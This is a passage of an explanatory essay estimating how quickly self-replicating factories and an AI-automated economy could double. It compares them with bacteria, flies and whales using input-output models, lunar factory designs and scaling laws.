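| Fuse-inserting robot | nearly finished robots, fuses | inserts the fuse |
| Von Neumann's machine | finished parts | finds and assembles the parts |
| Spiegelman's RNA | nucleotides, finished copying enzyme | provides the pattern for new strands |
| *Mycoplasma* | amino acids, fats and other molecules from its host | makes its proteins, DNA and membrane |
| Fruit fly | yeast, sugar, cornmeal | builds its whole body from digested food |
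| *E. coli* on minimal food | one sugar, salts | also makes its own amino acids |
| Cyanobacteria | light, carbon dioxide, water, salts | also makes its own sugar |
| Industry as a whole | ore, air, water, fuel, sunlight | makes everything except its workers |

The replicators near the top of the table can be very quick because something else does most of the work.

A fly takes in a few dozen kinds of small molecule and builds every muscle and nerve from them, whereas a robot factory that buys chips imports finished components. A fly's food supply can also easily keep up with it, since yeast can double in about two hours, while a chip factory takes years to build.

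### A factory on the Moon

The NASA team wanted to know whether an automated factory on the Moon could build copies of itself from lunar soil. The main difficulty was closure, or how much of itself the factory could supply.

Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a version of the design that starts with a 100-ton "seed". Some robots dig up soil around the factory, and others melt soil with focused sunlight to make a floor of basalt slabs. A chemical plant extracts the useful elements, a second section turns them into parts, tools and electronics, and a third assembles the parts. All the sections have to grow at the same relative rate.

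The seed was meant to reproduce its own mass in about a year. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the team assumed a mass of 100 tons partly because NASA could plausibly have launched that much to the Moon. The team did not get the figure by adding up the machines required, so it is no evidence that a complete set of industries would fit into 100 tons.

The team considered a closure of 90 to 96 per cent achievable and expected to send the remaining 4 to 10 per cent from Earth. These "vitamin parts", which a replicating machine system cannot produce itself, would be light but difficult to make, such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments.

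The National Space Society's website describes a separate design with a similar figure. A space factory would make components for solar power satellites, and about 90 per cent of each finished satellite would come from lunar material. The rest would be materials not found on the Moon and components too difficult to make in space. But this factory would make satellites rather than copies of itself, and its own equipment might need a larger share of special parts.

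### Why the last few per cent are hard

Imports can still limit the growth of a factory with 95 per cent closure. Suppose each 100-ton copy needs 5 tons of parts from Earth, and rockets deliver 50 tons a year, enough for ten new factories. The number of factories can double each year for four years, from one to 16, but after that it rises by only ten a year.

Raising closure to 99 per cent would cut imports to one ton per copy, so the deliveries could supply 50 new factories a year. This would allow only two more years of doubling. High closure delays the point at which imports limit growth, but removing the limit requires either complete closure or growing deliveries.

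The last few per cent are also hard to eliminate because making light parts can require heavy equipment. Suppose chips make up 2 of the 5 tons of imports, and the designers add a chip plant weighing 60 tons. If 5 per cent of the plant also has to come from Earth, each copy needs 3 tons of imported parts for the plant in addition to the 3 tons of imports other than chips, which raises the total from 5 tons to 6.

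A larger factory could make better use of the same plant. If the original factory weighed 1,000 tons, it would need 50 tons of imports per copy, including 20 tons of chips. If the plant could make all 20 tons of chips, imports would fall to 33 tons. Complete closure is therefore easier for a large system than for a small one, which is one reason a self-copying industry might have to start big.

A cell avoids this problem, because making a new protein usually takes another gene rather than another kind of factory.

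A later proposal, *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2013), doesn't require high closure at the start. It would land as little as 12 tonnes of equipment on the Moon over about 20 years, beginning with machines that cannot fully copy themselves and gradually making more of their parts locally. By the end, the industry might have anywhere from 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 humanoid robots to 40,000 tonnes and 100,000 robots. These results come from a simple model and differ by a factor of more than 250, so they are weak evidence of how fast such an industry would grow.

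The world's industry as a whole already makes all its own parts. The vitamin problem would return if one company or country tried to expand much faster than its suppliers. For the whole network, the question is how fast everything can grow together.

### Two sectors that need each other

A hypothetical economy has only two sectors, steel and machine tools. To raise its annual output by one tonne, each sector needs 0.1 tonnes of its own product and 0.4 tonnes of the other's. Expansion therefore takes 0.1 years of the sector's own output and 0.4 years of the other's.

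If machine tools were free and unlimited, the steel sector would need only its own steel to expand. It could then grow at a continuous rate of 1 / 0.1 = 10 a year, doubling every 25 days. The machine-tool sector could do the same if steel were free.

But neither product is free, so each sector has to supply both itself and the other. Let x₁ and x₂ be the two sectors' annual outputs and r the rate at which both grow. If all output goes into growth, then:

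x₁ = r × (0.1x₁ + 0.4x₂)

x₂ = r × (0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂)

The left side of each equation is what a sector produces, and the right side is how much of that product the two sectors use to expand. The equations are symmetrical, so the sectors can grow together at equal size. Setting x₁ = x₂ gives 1 = 0.5r, so r = 2 a year. The pair doubles about every four months, a fifth as fast as either sector could alone.

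For more than two sectors, it is easier to put the requirements in a table of numbers, or matrix:

M = | 0.1  0.4 |
    | 0.4  0.1 |

The two equations then become Mx = (1/r)x, where x is the list of outputs. Multiplying the outputs by the matrix must therefore change them all by the same factor, 1/r, which is called an eigenvalue. This matrix has two eigenvalues, 0.5 and −0.3, but the negative one would require one sector to have negative output. The growth rate is therefore one over the largest eigenvalue, 1 / 0.5 = 2 a year.

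The same thing can happen even if no sector depends heavily on another. Suppose there are 400 sectors, and each needs 0.1 years of its own output but only 0.001 years of each of the others'. These add up to 0.1 + 399 × 0.001 ≈ 0.5 years, so the economy again grows at a rate of about 2 per year. Making any one product free would hardly help, because the delay comes from hundreds of small requirements.

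Cells have a similar burden, because their ribosomes have to make all the cell's other proteins as well as their own. The parts of a cell therefore depend on each other too, and factories would still depend on each other if they were all in one place. Putting the steelworks next to the machine-tool factory would save transport, but a new steelworks would need just as many machine tools.

### From weeks to seven months

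Real economies have thousands of such links, and governments record many of them in input-output tables, which list what each industry buys from every other industry. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reports that in 1945 Leontief used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was within a couple of percentage points.

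Binder applies von Neumann's method for finding an economy's fastest possible growth to American tables for 2017. His main model, in Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, divides the economy into 398 sectors and adds two more for robots and computing. Each sector's output has three uses:

output = inputs used up + replacement of worn-out equipment + new equipment

x = Ax + Dx + rKx

A gives the inputs each sector uses up per dollar of output, D the replacements it needs each year, and K the buildings and equipment it has to own. Rearranging gives the same equation as before, Mx = (1/r)x, with M = (I − A − D)⁻¹K, where I is the identity matrix. The inverse adds up the whole supply chain, which for a new lathe includes the steel in the lathe, the steel that wears out while making that steel, and so on.

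Each number on the diagonal of M is a sector's payback time. Binder calculated these times for the present mix of energy sources and for an economy that runs on electricity from today's solar panels. The table shows his figures converted to days. The last row gives the largest eigenvalue, the equivalent figure for the whole economy.

| Sector | Payback with present energy sources (days) | Payback with solar electricity (days) |
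|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 | 4 |
| Electric power | 30 | 572 |
| Machine tools | 29 | 29 |
| Machine shops | 19 | 19 |
| Iron and steel | 18 | 19 |
| Material-handling equipment | 17 | 17 |
| Computing | 10 | 10 |
| **Whole economy** | **about 317** | **about 760** |

With present energy sources, every sector listed could pay for itself in six weeks or less if the others' products were free. But the whole economy can grow at a rate of at most 1.15 a year, doubling in about seven months. That limit is nearly eight times slower than the one for oil and gas, the slowest sector on the list.

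No single sector causes most of this delay. Even if all energy were free, the maximum growth rate would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year. Machine tools, steel and other equipment would then limit growth.

Solar power changes this, because building today's panels takes so much energy. Electric power alone takes 572 days to recoup what went into building it, and the whole economy's maximum growth rate falls to 0.48 a year, a doubling time of about 17 months. Electric power is now a clear bottleneck, and better panels would speed up growth a great deal.

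### What the calculation assumes

Binder assumes that AI and robots can do all the work people now do in production. In the simplest version of his model, their labour is free. He then adds the cost of building them. He assumes that a $30,000 robot body working around the clock replaces about four workers, and that one server can do the thinking for about 130. The table below gives the resulting doubling times in years, with no other changes to how the economy works.

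| How much factories run | Free labour | Expected cost of robots and computing | Ten times that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| At full capacity within present shifts | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.7 |
| Day and night, with stops for maintenance | 0.82 | 0.88 | 1.5 |
| Every hour of the week, with no stops | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.0 |

Running the factories for longer hours speeds up growth considerably because the same equipment produces more. The expected cost of robots and computing has little effect, but a tenfold increase in that cost would slow growth significantly. By the figures in Binder's 2026 article, this increase would lengthen the doubling time from about 11 months to 18 with factories running day and night, although he writes that it would not affect growth significantly.

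The seven-month figure uses the expected cost and the third row's working hours. It is shorter than the 0.88 years in the table because Binder also removes things that exist only for human workers, such as offices and drivers' cabs. The figure assumes that new equipment starts work immediately. Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* adds delays for construction and delivery, using the fastest building times achieved so far and allowing no time for permits. With these delays, the growth rate falls to 0.88 a year and the doubling time rises to about nine and a half months.

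Other changes could make growth faster. Part 3 finds that the American economy's maximum growth rate has more than halved since 1947, because factories now use more machinery and fewer workers for the same output. If robot labour were cheap, some older methods would allow faster growth. A 1947 steel mill, for example, needed more workers than a modern one but less equipment per tonne. Binder also considers cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. With such changes, his central estimate is a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months.

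His results don't depend much on using American data. Part 1 repeats the free-labour calculation for 18 wealthy countries, with coarser tables. Excluding Ireland and Britain, whose data look unreliable, the doubling times range from 1.0 years for France to 1.8 years for Germany.

Poorer ores would also slow growth only slightly. Binder estimates that over the first several doublings, copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two or three times as much equipment per tonne of metal, and iron mines about 1.5 times as much. Together, these increases would lower the growth rate by about 0.02 a year, because metal mining is a small part of the economy. Oil is a bigger problem, since building enough equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the reserves.

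The model also assumes there is no foreign trade, so it has no vitamin parts (parts a self-replicating system must get from outside). It assumes American factories could make the chips and machine tools that the United States now imports, and could do so by American methods.

Finally, the maximum rates require all output to go into growth. People now consume about four-fifths of it. Binder estimates that an automated economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months.

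### Starting with the wrong factories

An economy can reach its maximum growth rate only if its sectors are in the right proportions. To grow that fast, the American economy would have to raise machinery from 1.1 per cent of its output to 17 per cent, and basic metals from 0.6 to 6.7 per cent. Hotels and shops can't make lathes, so it would first have to use its few machine-tool factories to build more.

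Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models this change, using energy production as a measure of the economy's size. If half of output were invested and new equipment took six months to start operating, the first doubling of energy production would take 4.3 years. The second would take 2.3 years, because by then the economy would have more of the right factories. Bacteria also pause when their food changes, often for an hour or so, while they make the enzymes for the new food.

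Chips could delay the transition for longer, because chip factories are slow to start production. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that even very high spending might not expand such a complicated industry quickly enough, and that the shortage might appear only after several doublings. Binder replied that chips are too small a share of total equipment to limit an economy already built for growth, and that such an economy could make up for long production times by expanding its chip industry. He was also sceptical of a chip bottleneck in growth from today's factories, but acknowledged that his tables might not show one within a larger sector. This is a serious gap in the 71-sector tables he uses for the transition, because an average for all electronics is a poor guide to how fast the most advanced chip factories can multiply.

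An Effective Altruism Forum user who reposted Forethought's interview with Binder raises the broader objection that Binder's analyses show such growth is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". This is fair, because the model doesn't estimate whether AI will be able to do all the work, or whether owners and governments would choose to put so much output into new factories. Binder expects competition between countries and companies to push them to do so, but that argument is separate from the calculation.

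The objection matters less for the comparison with living things, because the fruit fly's doubling time is also a best case. The economy's best-case doubling time of seven months is still about 180 times as long as the fly's 1.2 days.

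## Is life fast because of its materials or because of its size?

A single *E. coli* weighs about a trillionth of a gram, while Binder's aluminium cell weighs 200 tonnes and is only one part of an industry. Large organisms also reproduce slowly. Some of the gap in replication speed between bacteria and factories may therefore come from size rather than materials.

### Copying time and mass

In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle plotted replication time against mass for 126 species and nine artificial systems. The heaviest had nearly 10²⁰ times the mass of the lightest. They drew this trend line through the points:

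t = 1.78 × 10⁷ × M^(1/4)

Here t is the replication time in seconds and M is the mass in kilograms. Replication time grows with the fourth root of mass, so a replicator 10,000 times as heavy takes only ten times as long.

For a bacterium of 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms, M^(1/4) is about 1.78 × 10⁻⁴, so t is about 3,200 seconds, or 53 minutes. For a one-kilogram animal, t is 1.78 × 10⁷ seconds, or nearly seven months. For a 100-tonne system, M^(1/4) is about 17.8, so t is about ten years.

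On this line, a 100-tonne organism replicates 100,000 times more slowly than a bacterium. An industry that doubles in a year is only about 26,000 times slower than *E. coli* in broth, so size alone could explain the whole gap if machines followed the same line.

The book's appendix defines replication time as gestation for mammals and birds, the time to first flowering for trees, and the time between divisions for bacteria. Only the last is a doubling time. Gestation differs from doubling time because a newborn mammal still has to grow up before it can reproduce, and it may have many siblings.

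The table compares the line with three organisms and some of the book's artificial systems. Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt proposed auxons in the 1990s as machines that would build solar collectors and more auxons out of desert soil.

| Replicator | Mass | Time on the trend line | Actual or proposed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | 10⁻¹⁵ kg | 53 minutes | 20 minutes in broth |
| Fruit fly | 1 milligram | 6.5 days | 7 days from egg to adult |
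| Guinea pig | 1 kg | 7 months | just over 2 months' gestation |
| Auxon | 20 kg | 14 months | 4.6 months (proposed) |
| 3D printer | 200–500 kg | 2.1–2.7 years | 1–3 months ("effective" time) |
| NASA's lunar factory | 100 tonnes | 10 years | 1 year (proposed) |
| Replicating space probe | 443 tonnes | 14.5 years | 53.7 years (proposed) |

On a chart covering 20 powers of ten, the auxons, the factory and the probe all lie close to the line, as Freitas and Merkle write, but the factory is ten times faster than the line and the probe nearly four times slower. A forecaster therefore can't use the line to determine whether an industry would double in one year or ten.

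### Factories and whales

Machine industry is not slow for its size compared with blue whales, which weigh around 100 tonnes each. Suppose a female has her first calf at eight and another every two and a half years, half the calves are female, and none of the whales die. The population would then grow by a little under 10 per cent a year and double in about seven years. Binder's best case for the American economy is a doubling time of seven months, and Davidson and Hadshar expect about a year for robots.

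It may even be fast. Nobody knows how much the smallest complete set of mines, mills and factories would weigh, but 100 tonnes is probably far too low. For a million tonnes the line gives 100 years, although that is an extrapolation, since no animal or tree is nearly that heavy.

A factory differs from a bacterium in both size and materials, so comparing their replication speeds doesn't show which difference matters. Comparing equal masses is also difficult, because the result depends on what counts as one replicator. A hundred tonnes of duckweed on a lake can double in a couple of days, but it consists of many tiny plants that can each reproduce alone, whereas a robot needs the rest of industry to reproduce.

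Materials may matter partly because they limit how small a replicator can be. Life's chemistry works inside a cell a thousandth of a millimetre wide, so its replicating unit can be tiny. A small furnace loses most of its heat, so an industry that smelts metal has to start big.

The evidence for the machine half of this comparison is thin. Most of the artificial points are proposals, and the NASA team assumed its factory's mass rather than calculating it. The 3D printers exist, but they don't make complete copies of themselves. A LEGO robot built by Jackrit Suthakorn and Gregory Chirikjian did assemble a copy, and it lies far below the line. Freitas and Merkle attribute this to its simplicity. They list factors besides mass that affect replication time, including the number of parts, how much of the work other systems do, and how disordered the feedstock is.

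Freitas and Merkle also use the trend to explain why nobody has built a large self-replicating factory. Growing a millionfold takes about 20 doublings. If each doubling takes from about a month to a year, an investor has to pay skilled operators for two to 20 years before the factory makes anything to sell, and by then the factory may be obsolete. Cheap AI labour would remove much of the cost of operators, but the investor would still have to wait.

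### Why small things grow faster

The high ratio of surface to volume that makes a small furnace lose heat is useful to a small replicator. For a cube of width L, the ratio is 6/L. At the density of water, a cube one metre wide has 0.006 square metres of surface per kilogram, while one a thousandth of a millimetre wide has 6,000. Davidson and Hadshar mention this as a reason small objects are quicker to build, since they have more surface per kilogram to take in material.

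Heat also has to leave through the surface. If each square metre can shed 1,000 watts, the one-metre cube can shed 6 watts per kilogram and a one-centimetre cube can shed 600. Heat removal doesn't limit industry today, because the things people have built use only about 0.016 watts per kilogram on average.

Small machines also move things over shorter distances. Suppose a robot arm's hand moves at one metre a second and carries each part one metre. An arm a thousandth as long, moving its hand at the same speed, would finish each trip in a millisecond instead of a second. Its parts would be scaled down equally, so it would need the same number of trips to assemble a copy of itself and would finish in a thousandth of the time. Copying time is then proportional to the arm's length or, for a given shape, to the cube root of its mass.

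Freitas and Merkle expect machines of a fixed design to follow this cube-root rule rather than the fourth-root rule for organisms. A replicator 10²⁰ times heavier would take 100,000 times as long to copy itself under the fourth-root rule, and nearly five million times as long under the cube-root rule. They add that nobody has fully investigated which rule self-copying machines would follow.

The fourth root in biology comes from metabolism. An animal's power consumption rises roughly as M^(3/4), so a heavier animal has less power for each kilogram it must build:

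time to build a body ∝ M / M^(3/4) = M^(1/4)

Large animals also start life smaller relative to their parents. A bacterium splits in half, while a newborn blue whale weighs only 2 or 3 per cent as much as its mother and has to grow the rest.

Freitas and Merkle attribute the M^(3/4) rule to the branching networks, such as blood vessels, that supply a large body. *Monster Pumps*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, argues that these networks are badly designed. A heart pumps in pulses, which can bounce back where blood vessels divide. Joints that prevent this require the total volume of vessels to grow too quickly with body size. Vessels to and from the heart also run close together and leak heat to each other. Engineers can use continuous pumps, and the post estimates that well-designed large animals could have metabolisms thousands of times faster.

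A note added to the post weakens this explanation. According to the note, biologists have no good theory of the M^(3/4) rule, and smaller data sets depart from it substantially. Trees also grow slowly, even though they have no hearts. The argument still gives a reason not to assume that big machines must be slow, since engineers already move fluids and heat through very large industrial plants.

### What large animals do with their energy

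*What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?* reports that when energy is scarce, many kinds of single-celled organism use about 10 MJ for each kilogram of dry weight they grow, not counting the energy in the food that becomes part of the cell. At this rate, *E. coli* doubling every 56 minutes on glucose and salts would use about 600 watts per kilogram of living weight.

A human body uses about 100 watts, or 1.4 watts per kilogram. If a kilogram of human tissue took as much energy to make as a kilogram of bacteria, a 70-kilogram adult would use enough energy in about a month to build another adult. People take nearly two decades to grow up. Their bodies use most of their energy to stay warm, move, think and repair themselves.

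A commenter replying to Davidson and Hadshar on LessWrong argues that large organisms reproduce slowly mainly because they spend most of their energy on staying alive, and plays down the effect of size on metabolism. The commenter first claimed that a hummingbird and an elephant do not differ much in metabolic rate, but conceded that the example was weak after another user replied that the difference was about a hundredfold per kilogram. The fourth-root rule gives about a 32-fold difference between a four-gram bird and a four-tonne elephant. Both effects are therefore large, but only the effect of size has an obvious counterpart in machines, because a factory does not have to spend most of its energy on maintaining itself.

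### Small units in a heap

The same commenter makes the stronger point that small units have plenty of exposed surface only while they stay apart. When they pile up, the ones inside can exchange heat and materials with the outside only through their neighbours, so the heap behaves much like one large object. An ocean can delay this by carrying heat away, but that doesn't help the cells of a large animal.

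Algae growing on sunlight show how much this can matter. A sunny site receives about 200 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. If algae store 5 per cent of that, which is about the best that photosynthesis achieves, they store 10 watts per square metre. Making a kilogram of dry algae takes at least 21.6 MJ, so:

time to add their own weight ≈ 25 days × dry kilograms per square metre

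A thin film of cells weighing 10 grams per square metre could double in about six hours. A thicker film weighing one kilogram per square metre would need 25 days, however quickly each cell could divide, because adding cells underneath doesn't increase the amount of light the film catches.

Large equipment can avoid the problem by being flat. Binder's solar panel design in *The AI industrial explosion part 4* is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, which robots would unroll across the ground. A strip a kilometre long has as much surface per kilogram as a strip a metre long.

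Everything people have built weighs 1.1 trillion tonnes. Spread over the Earth, that comes to about 2.2 kilograms per square metre, or roughly a millimetre of concrete. The commenter notes that existing industry is already spread out, but estimates the layer at about a centimetre, so crowding would begin somewhat later than the commenter suggests.

By this argument, tiny machines would lose much of their advantage once there were enough of them, especially if they ran on sunlight. They would still benefit from short distances, since a small arm completes its movements quickly even inside a heap. A blast furnace would not benefit from being flat, because it has to be compact to keep its heat.

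### Is biology a ceiling?

Davidson and Hadshar called days or weeks an "upper bound" on how fast robots could double. A reader objected that evolution had no reason to find the shortest possible doubling time, and that nobody would treat a cheetah's speed as the limit for a machine. The reader thought biological doubling speeds were closer to a minimum for what good designers could achieve.

One of the two authors agreed that "upper bound" was wrong, but did not accept that the figures were a minimum either. Designers might beat the fruit fly's speed, or they might find that anything able to rebuild a whole economy has to be more complicated than a fly, and slower. This seems the better position, because the fly reproduces quickly but does not do the work of industry.

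Others think evolution leaves less room for improvement. The LessWrong question *Does biology reliably find the global maximum, or at least get close?* discusses Jacob Cannell's claim that the abilities of living things are within a factor of ten of the best possible. One of his examples is that cells operate close to the Landauer limit, the minimum energy physically required to erase one bit of information. In *Beware of the speed of E. coli replication*, Trafton (2013) similarly describes England's heat calculation as showing that *E. coli* replicates nearly as efficiently as possible.

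But using little energy is different from growing quickly, as England recognised. Even if Cannell's factor of ten applied to growth, a fly-like replicator could double in about three hours.

Farm chickens grow faster than their wild relatives, which is direct evidence that evolution has not made life as fast as it could be. In the wild, an animal that grew as fast as possible might starve in a bad season or be too slow to escape a predator. Asimov Press suggests that researchers could make bacteria divide faster by selecting for quick mutants or by simplifying their ribosomes.

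Bacteria probably replicate closer to their maximum speed than large animals do. Their generations are very short, and Freitas and Merkle estimate that about 10³¹ of them are alive, compared with 3 × 10¹¹ birds, so natural selection has had far more variants to work on. When food is plentiful, bacteria that divide faster also quickly outnumber slower ones. Their speed is therefore better evidence of a biological limit than the speed of a rat or a whale.

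Freitas and Merkle treat biology as the minimum that artificial replicators should eventually achieve. They think molecular-scale machines could be 10 to 100 times more efficient than organisms of the same size. But according to their own chart, a molecular machine they designed would have to copy itself at least 1,000 times faster to match biology.

### What machines have that organisms lack

Machines have an advantage in power, since an electric car's motor can deliver a few thousand watts per kilogram at its peak, roughly ten times as much as muscle. But a factory contains much besides motors. Binder's aluminium cell draws about 1.2 megawatts and weighs 200 tonnes, which works out to 6 watts per kilogram. That is about four times the figure for a human body and a hundredth of that for *E. coli* growing on glucose and salts.

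The LessWrong commenter estimates doubling time from such figures. If industrial equipment takes about 100 MJ per kilogram to make and runs at 1 to 10 watts per kilogram, it needs between four months and three years to handle as much energy as went into making it. The commenter's estimate is several months to a year, which fits only the upper part of the power range. More powerful equipment would shorten this time if it didn't take more energy to build.

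Machines can also get their power through a wire, whereas a cow has to carry a large stomach and spend much of the day chewing. A machine such as a lathe can therefore devote more of its weight to its job. But somebody still has to build the power station, and even if energy were free, the economy in Binder's model would speed up only modestly.

Factories can also separate jobs that a cell must do in one place. Every part of a cell must tolerate the same temperature and water, whereas a steelworks can run at 1,500 °C next to a workshop at 20 °C. A broken machine can go to a repair shop instead of carrying its own means of repair.

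A computer can copy a machine's design in seconds. This does little to shorten any one doubling, since even in bacteria, copying DNA doesn't usually limit how fast cells divide. Fast copying matters more for spreading improvements. A useful mutation in a fly spreads over many generations, mostly through that fly's descendants, while an engineer can send a better design to every factory on the same day. Each factory would still need time to change its equipment.

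## How much faster could machines copy themselves if they were designed for it?

Manufacturers build solar panels and machine tools to last for decades, choose materials for performance and price, and buy parts from distant suppliers. An engineer who cared mainly about how fast machines could copy themselves would make different choices, many of which need no new physics.

### Equipment with a short life

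In an industry that doubles every year, half the machines are less than a year old. In one that doubles every 13 days, about 96 per cent are less than two months old. An industry growing this fast therefore gets little benefit from equipment that lasts 25 years.

Early output is also worth more than late output, because the industry can use it to grow sooner. If a machine works steadily for L years and the industry grows at a continuous rate r, discounting later output at the growth rate gives:

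worth of a machine ∝ (1 − e^(−rL)) / r

When the industry doubles every year, a machine that lasts one year is worth half as much as one that lasts forever, so the short-lived machine is the better choice if it takes less than half as much work to build. When doubling takes 13 days, the two machines are worth almost exactly the same, so the short-lived one is worth choosing for nearly any saving in work.

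Short-lived equipment becomes a drawback when growth stops, because an industry whose equipment lasts a year has to rebuild all of it every year just to stay the same size. Light equipment may also work less well. For example, a thin machine tool bends and vibrates more as it cuts, so the parts it makes are less accurate.

### Common materials in place of rare ones

Replacing a scarce material usually makes a part bigger or less efficient. The magnet comparisons below use figures from *Experiments in 3D Printing Electric Motors* (Ellery, Elaskri and colleagues, 2025), and the switch and battery figures come from Binder.

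| Usual choice | Substitute | What the substitute costs |
|---|---|---|
| Copper wire | Aluminium wire | 1.6 times the resistance at the same thickness |
| Neodymium magnets | Ferrite magnets, mostly iron oxide | 3 to 11 times the volume of magnet |
| Neodymium magnets | Alnico magnets (aluminium, nickel, cobalt, iron) | 2 to 7 times the volume, and they lose their magnetism easily |
| Silicon carbide power switches | Silicon switches | a magnetic core 2.7 times as heavy in the converter |
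| Lithium-ion batteries | Iron-air batteries | about 55 per cent of the energy comes back, instead of 85 to 90 per cent |

Aluminium works well in power lines, where the thicker wire it requires does little harm. An aluminium wire with the same resistance as a copper one weighs about half as much. It takes about the same energy to make as the copper wire, by Binder's figures for embodied energy.

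The wire in a motor has to fit into narrow slots. Aluminium wire in the same slots gives off 1.6 times as much heat as copper at the same current. To give off no more heat than with copper, the motor would have to run on about 22 per cent less current, which would reduce its turning force by about as much. A designer could avoid this by making the motor larger.

Some motors don't need permanent magnets. A switched reluctance motor, for example, uses electromagnets to pull a steel rotor round, but it needs more complex control electronics.

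If motors account for a fifth of the work of building a robot, and replacing a scarce material in them makes them take 1.5 times as much work to build, the robot's doubling time rises by 10 per cent. The substitution is worthwhile only if a shortage of the material would slow growth by more than that.

### Making metal without melting the ore

The FFC process, named after its inventors Fray, Farthing and Chen, can make metals at lower temperatures than a blast furnace. *Electrolysis in reduced gravitational environments* describes how it works. A metal oxide sits in a bath of molten salt, usually calcium chloride, at about 900 °C. The oxide stays solid while an electric current draws its oxygen through the salt to the other electrode, leaving metal behind.

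*A Comprehensive Review of Lunar-based Manufacturing and Construction* (2024) compares the salt bath with melting lunar soil and passing a current straight through it. Melting the soil needs no separate salt, but takes temperatures of 1,600 to 1,800 °C. In an experiment with imitation lunar soil, the salt bath removed 96 per cent of the oxygen at about 950 °C.

The lower temperature has drawbacks. The oxygen has to diffuse out of solid grains, and the bath turns a mixture of oxides into a mixture of metals.

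Iron can be made at much lower temperatures. The iron-air batteries in Binder's design start out full of iron ore, which their first charge turns into metal in an alkaline solution. But processes in water can be slow, as with copper refining. *Metal Recovery from Lunar Regolith via Deep Eutectic Solvent Electrolysis* explores another low-temperature method for lunar soil, which uses salt mixtures that melt easily. It describes molten salt as the most common approach today, however.

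### Ellery's lunar factory

Alex Ellery, a space engineer at Carleton University, combines several of these changes in a design for a self-replicating machine on the Moon. *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods* (Ellery, 2020) puts the machine's mass at about 10 tonnes, a tenth that of the NASA team's lunar seed. Ellery wants to use as few materials as possible, because each extra one requires equipment to make it, which the machine must also be able to copy.

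*Life without organic molecules* (Ellery, 2018) lists materials for a machine that could copy itself on the Moon. Iron, aluminium and bound lunar soil would form the structure. Wires would be aluminium, nickel or an alloy of iron, nickel and cobalt, and magnets would be cobalt ferrite or iron alloys. Glass and ceramics would provide insulation. Silicones would replace ordinary plastics because they need less carbon, which is scarce on the Moon.

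The list leaves out computer chips because Ellery thinks copying a chip factory on the Moon is implausible. He would use vacuum tubes, which need only a few materials, including nickel, tungsten and glass, but perform far worse than chips. ENIAC, an American computer completed in 1945, had about 18,000 tubes and could do far less than a cheap modern chip. It used 150 kilowatts and weighed about 27 tonnes, nearly three times as much as Ellery's whole machine.

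Ellery hopes to use fewer tubes by wiring them into small neural networks instead of a general-purpose computer. His team has built a trial network and used it to steer a small rover, according to *Researchers Developing Self-Replicating 3D Printers for the Moon*.

The machine would get most of its metals with the FFC process. Lunar soil is a mixture of silicon, aluminium, iron and other oxides, so putting it straight into the salt bath would produce what Ellery calls "mongrel alloys", which he thinks are useful mainly for structures. His machine therefore has to purify the oxides first. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, gives the reactions, which for aluminium work as follows:

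1. Hydrochloric acid breaks down anorthite, a common lunar mineral, into aluminium chloride, calcium chloride and silica.
2. Heating the aluminium chloride to 100 °C turns it into aluminium hydroxide and releases acid for reuse.
3. Heating the hydroxide to 400 °C leaves pure aluminium oxide.
4. The salt bath, at about 950 °C, removes the oxygen and leaves aluminium.

The calcium chloride from the first step can go into the salt bath. The oxygen eats away the bath's graphite electrode, so the machine has to capture the resulting carbon gases and recover the carbon from them. The last step of that recovery runs at 1,400 °C, so the design still needs very hot equipment.

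The machine also needs sodium and chlorine, which are scarce on the Moon, so Ellery would send them from Earth as ordinary salt. The machine recycles its salt, but each copy needs its own stock, which makes salt a vitamin part. Ellery sees this as a safety feature, because people could stop the machines from multiplying by withholding salt. This would not work on Earth, where the machines could get salt from the sea.

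### Three to six months per copy?

Ellery expects each copy to take three to six months. His 2020 paper supports this with an energy calculation that treats the whole machine as aluminium, takes 350 MJ of heat to produce each kilogram, and assumes a power supply of one megawatt:

time to make the metal ≈ 10,000 kg × 350 MJ per kg / 1 MW = 3.5 million seconds, or about 40 days

The energy figure is generous, at more than four times Binder's 76 MJ per kilogram for aluminium. But the calculation leaves out the time to dig up the soil, make the parts and assemble them. One reaction in the 2025 paper grows quartz crystals for sensors and takes 40 to 80 days. The crystals could grow while other work continued, but they would still take up a large part of a three-month cycle.

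A machine must also copy its power supply, which may be heavy. In 2025 Ellery assumed that a 20-tonne factory would need two megawatts, which he equates with a solar array 100 metres on each side. If the array weighed one kilogram per square metre, it would add 10 tonnes, and it would produce no power during the Moon's two-week nights. Ellery now prefers a nuclear reactor, but extracting thorium to fuel it adds a chemical process that he says is more complex than the others.

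Ellery relies on 3D printers to make the parts. He compares a printer to a ribosome because one printer can make many different shapes. But a printer typically adds layers 0.05 to 0.1 millimetres thick, so a part 100 millimetres tall takes 1,000 to 2,000 layers. Many printed surfaces then need finishing on another machine.

The most advanced part Ellery's team has built is an electric motor. They printed its parts with three different techniques and assembled them by hand. It ran at 700 revolutions a minute, but they called it "too inferior for practical utility". The main problem was its coils, because they had a few turns of wide copper ribbon instead of many turns of thin wire. The team also made a copy of a commercial motor with ordinary wire and a printed rotor and magnets, and it reached 54 per cent of the original's speed.

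The first motor also contained copper and neodymium, neither of which is on the list of lunar materials. The team says aluminium foil could replace the copper. In 2018 Ellery had not yet printed a vacuum tube or a sensor. Carleton University lists a 2024 demonstration of a reactor for extracting aluminium from lunar soil. These tests of separate parts are useful, but they give little indication of how long a complete machine would take to copy itself.

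### A solar power system that repays its energy in ten days

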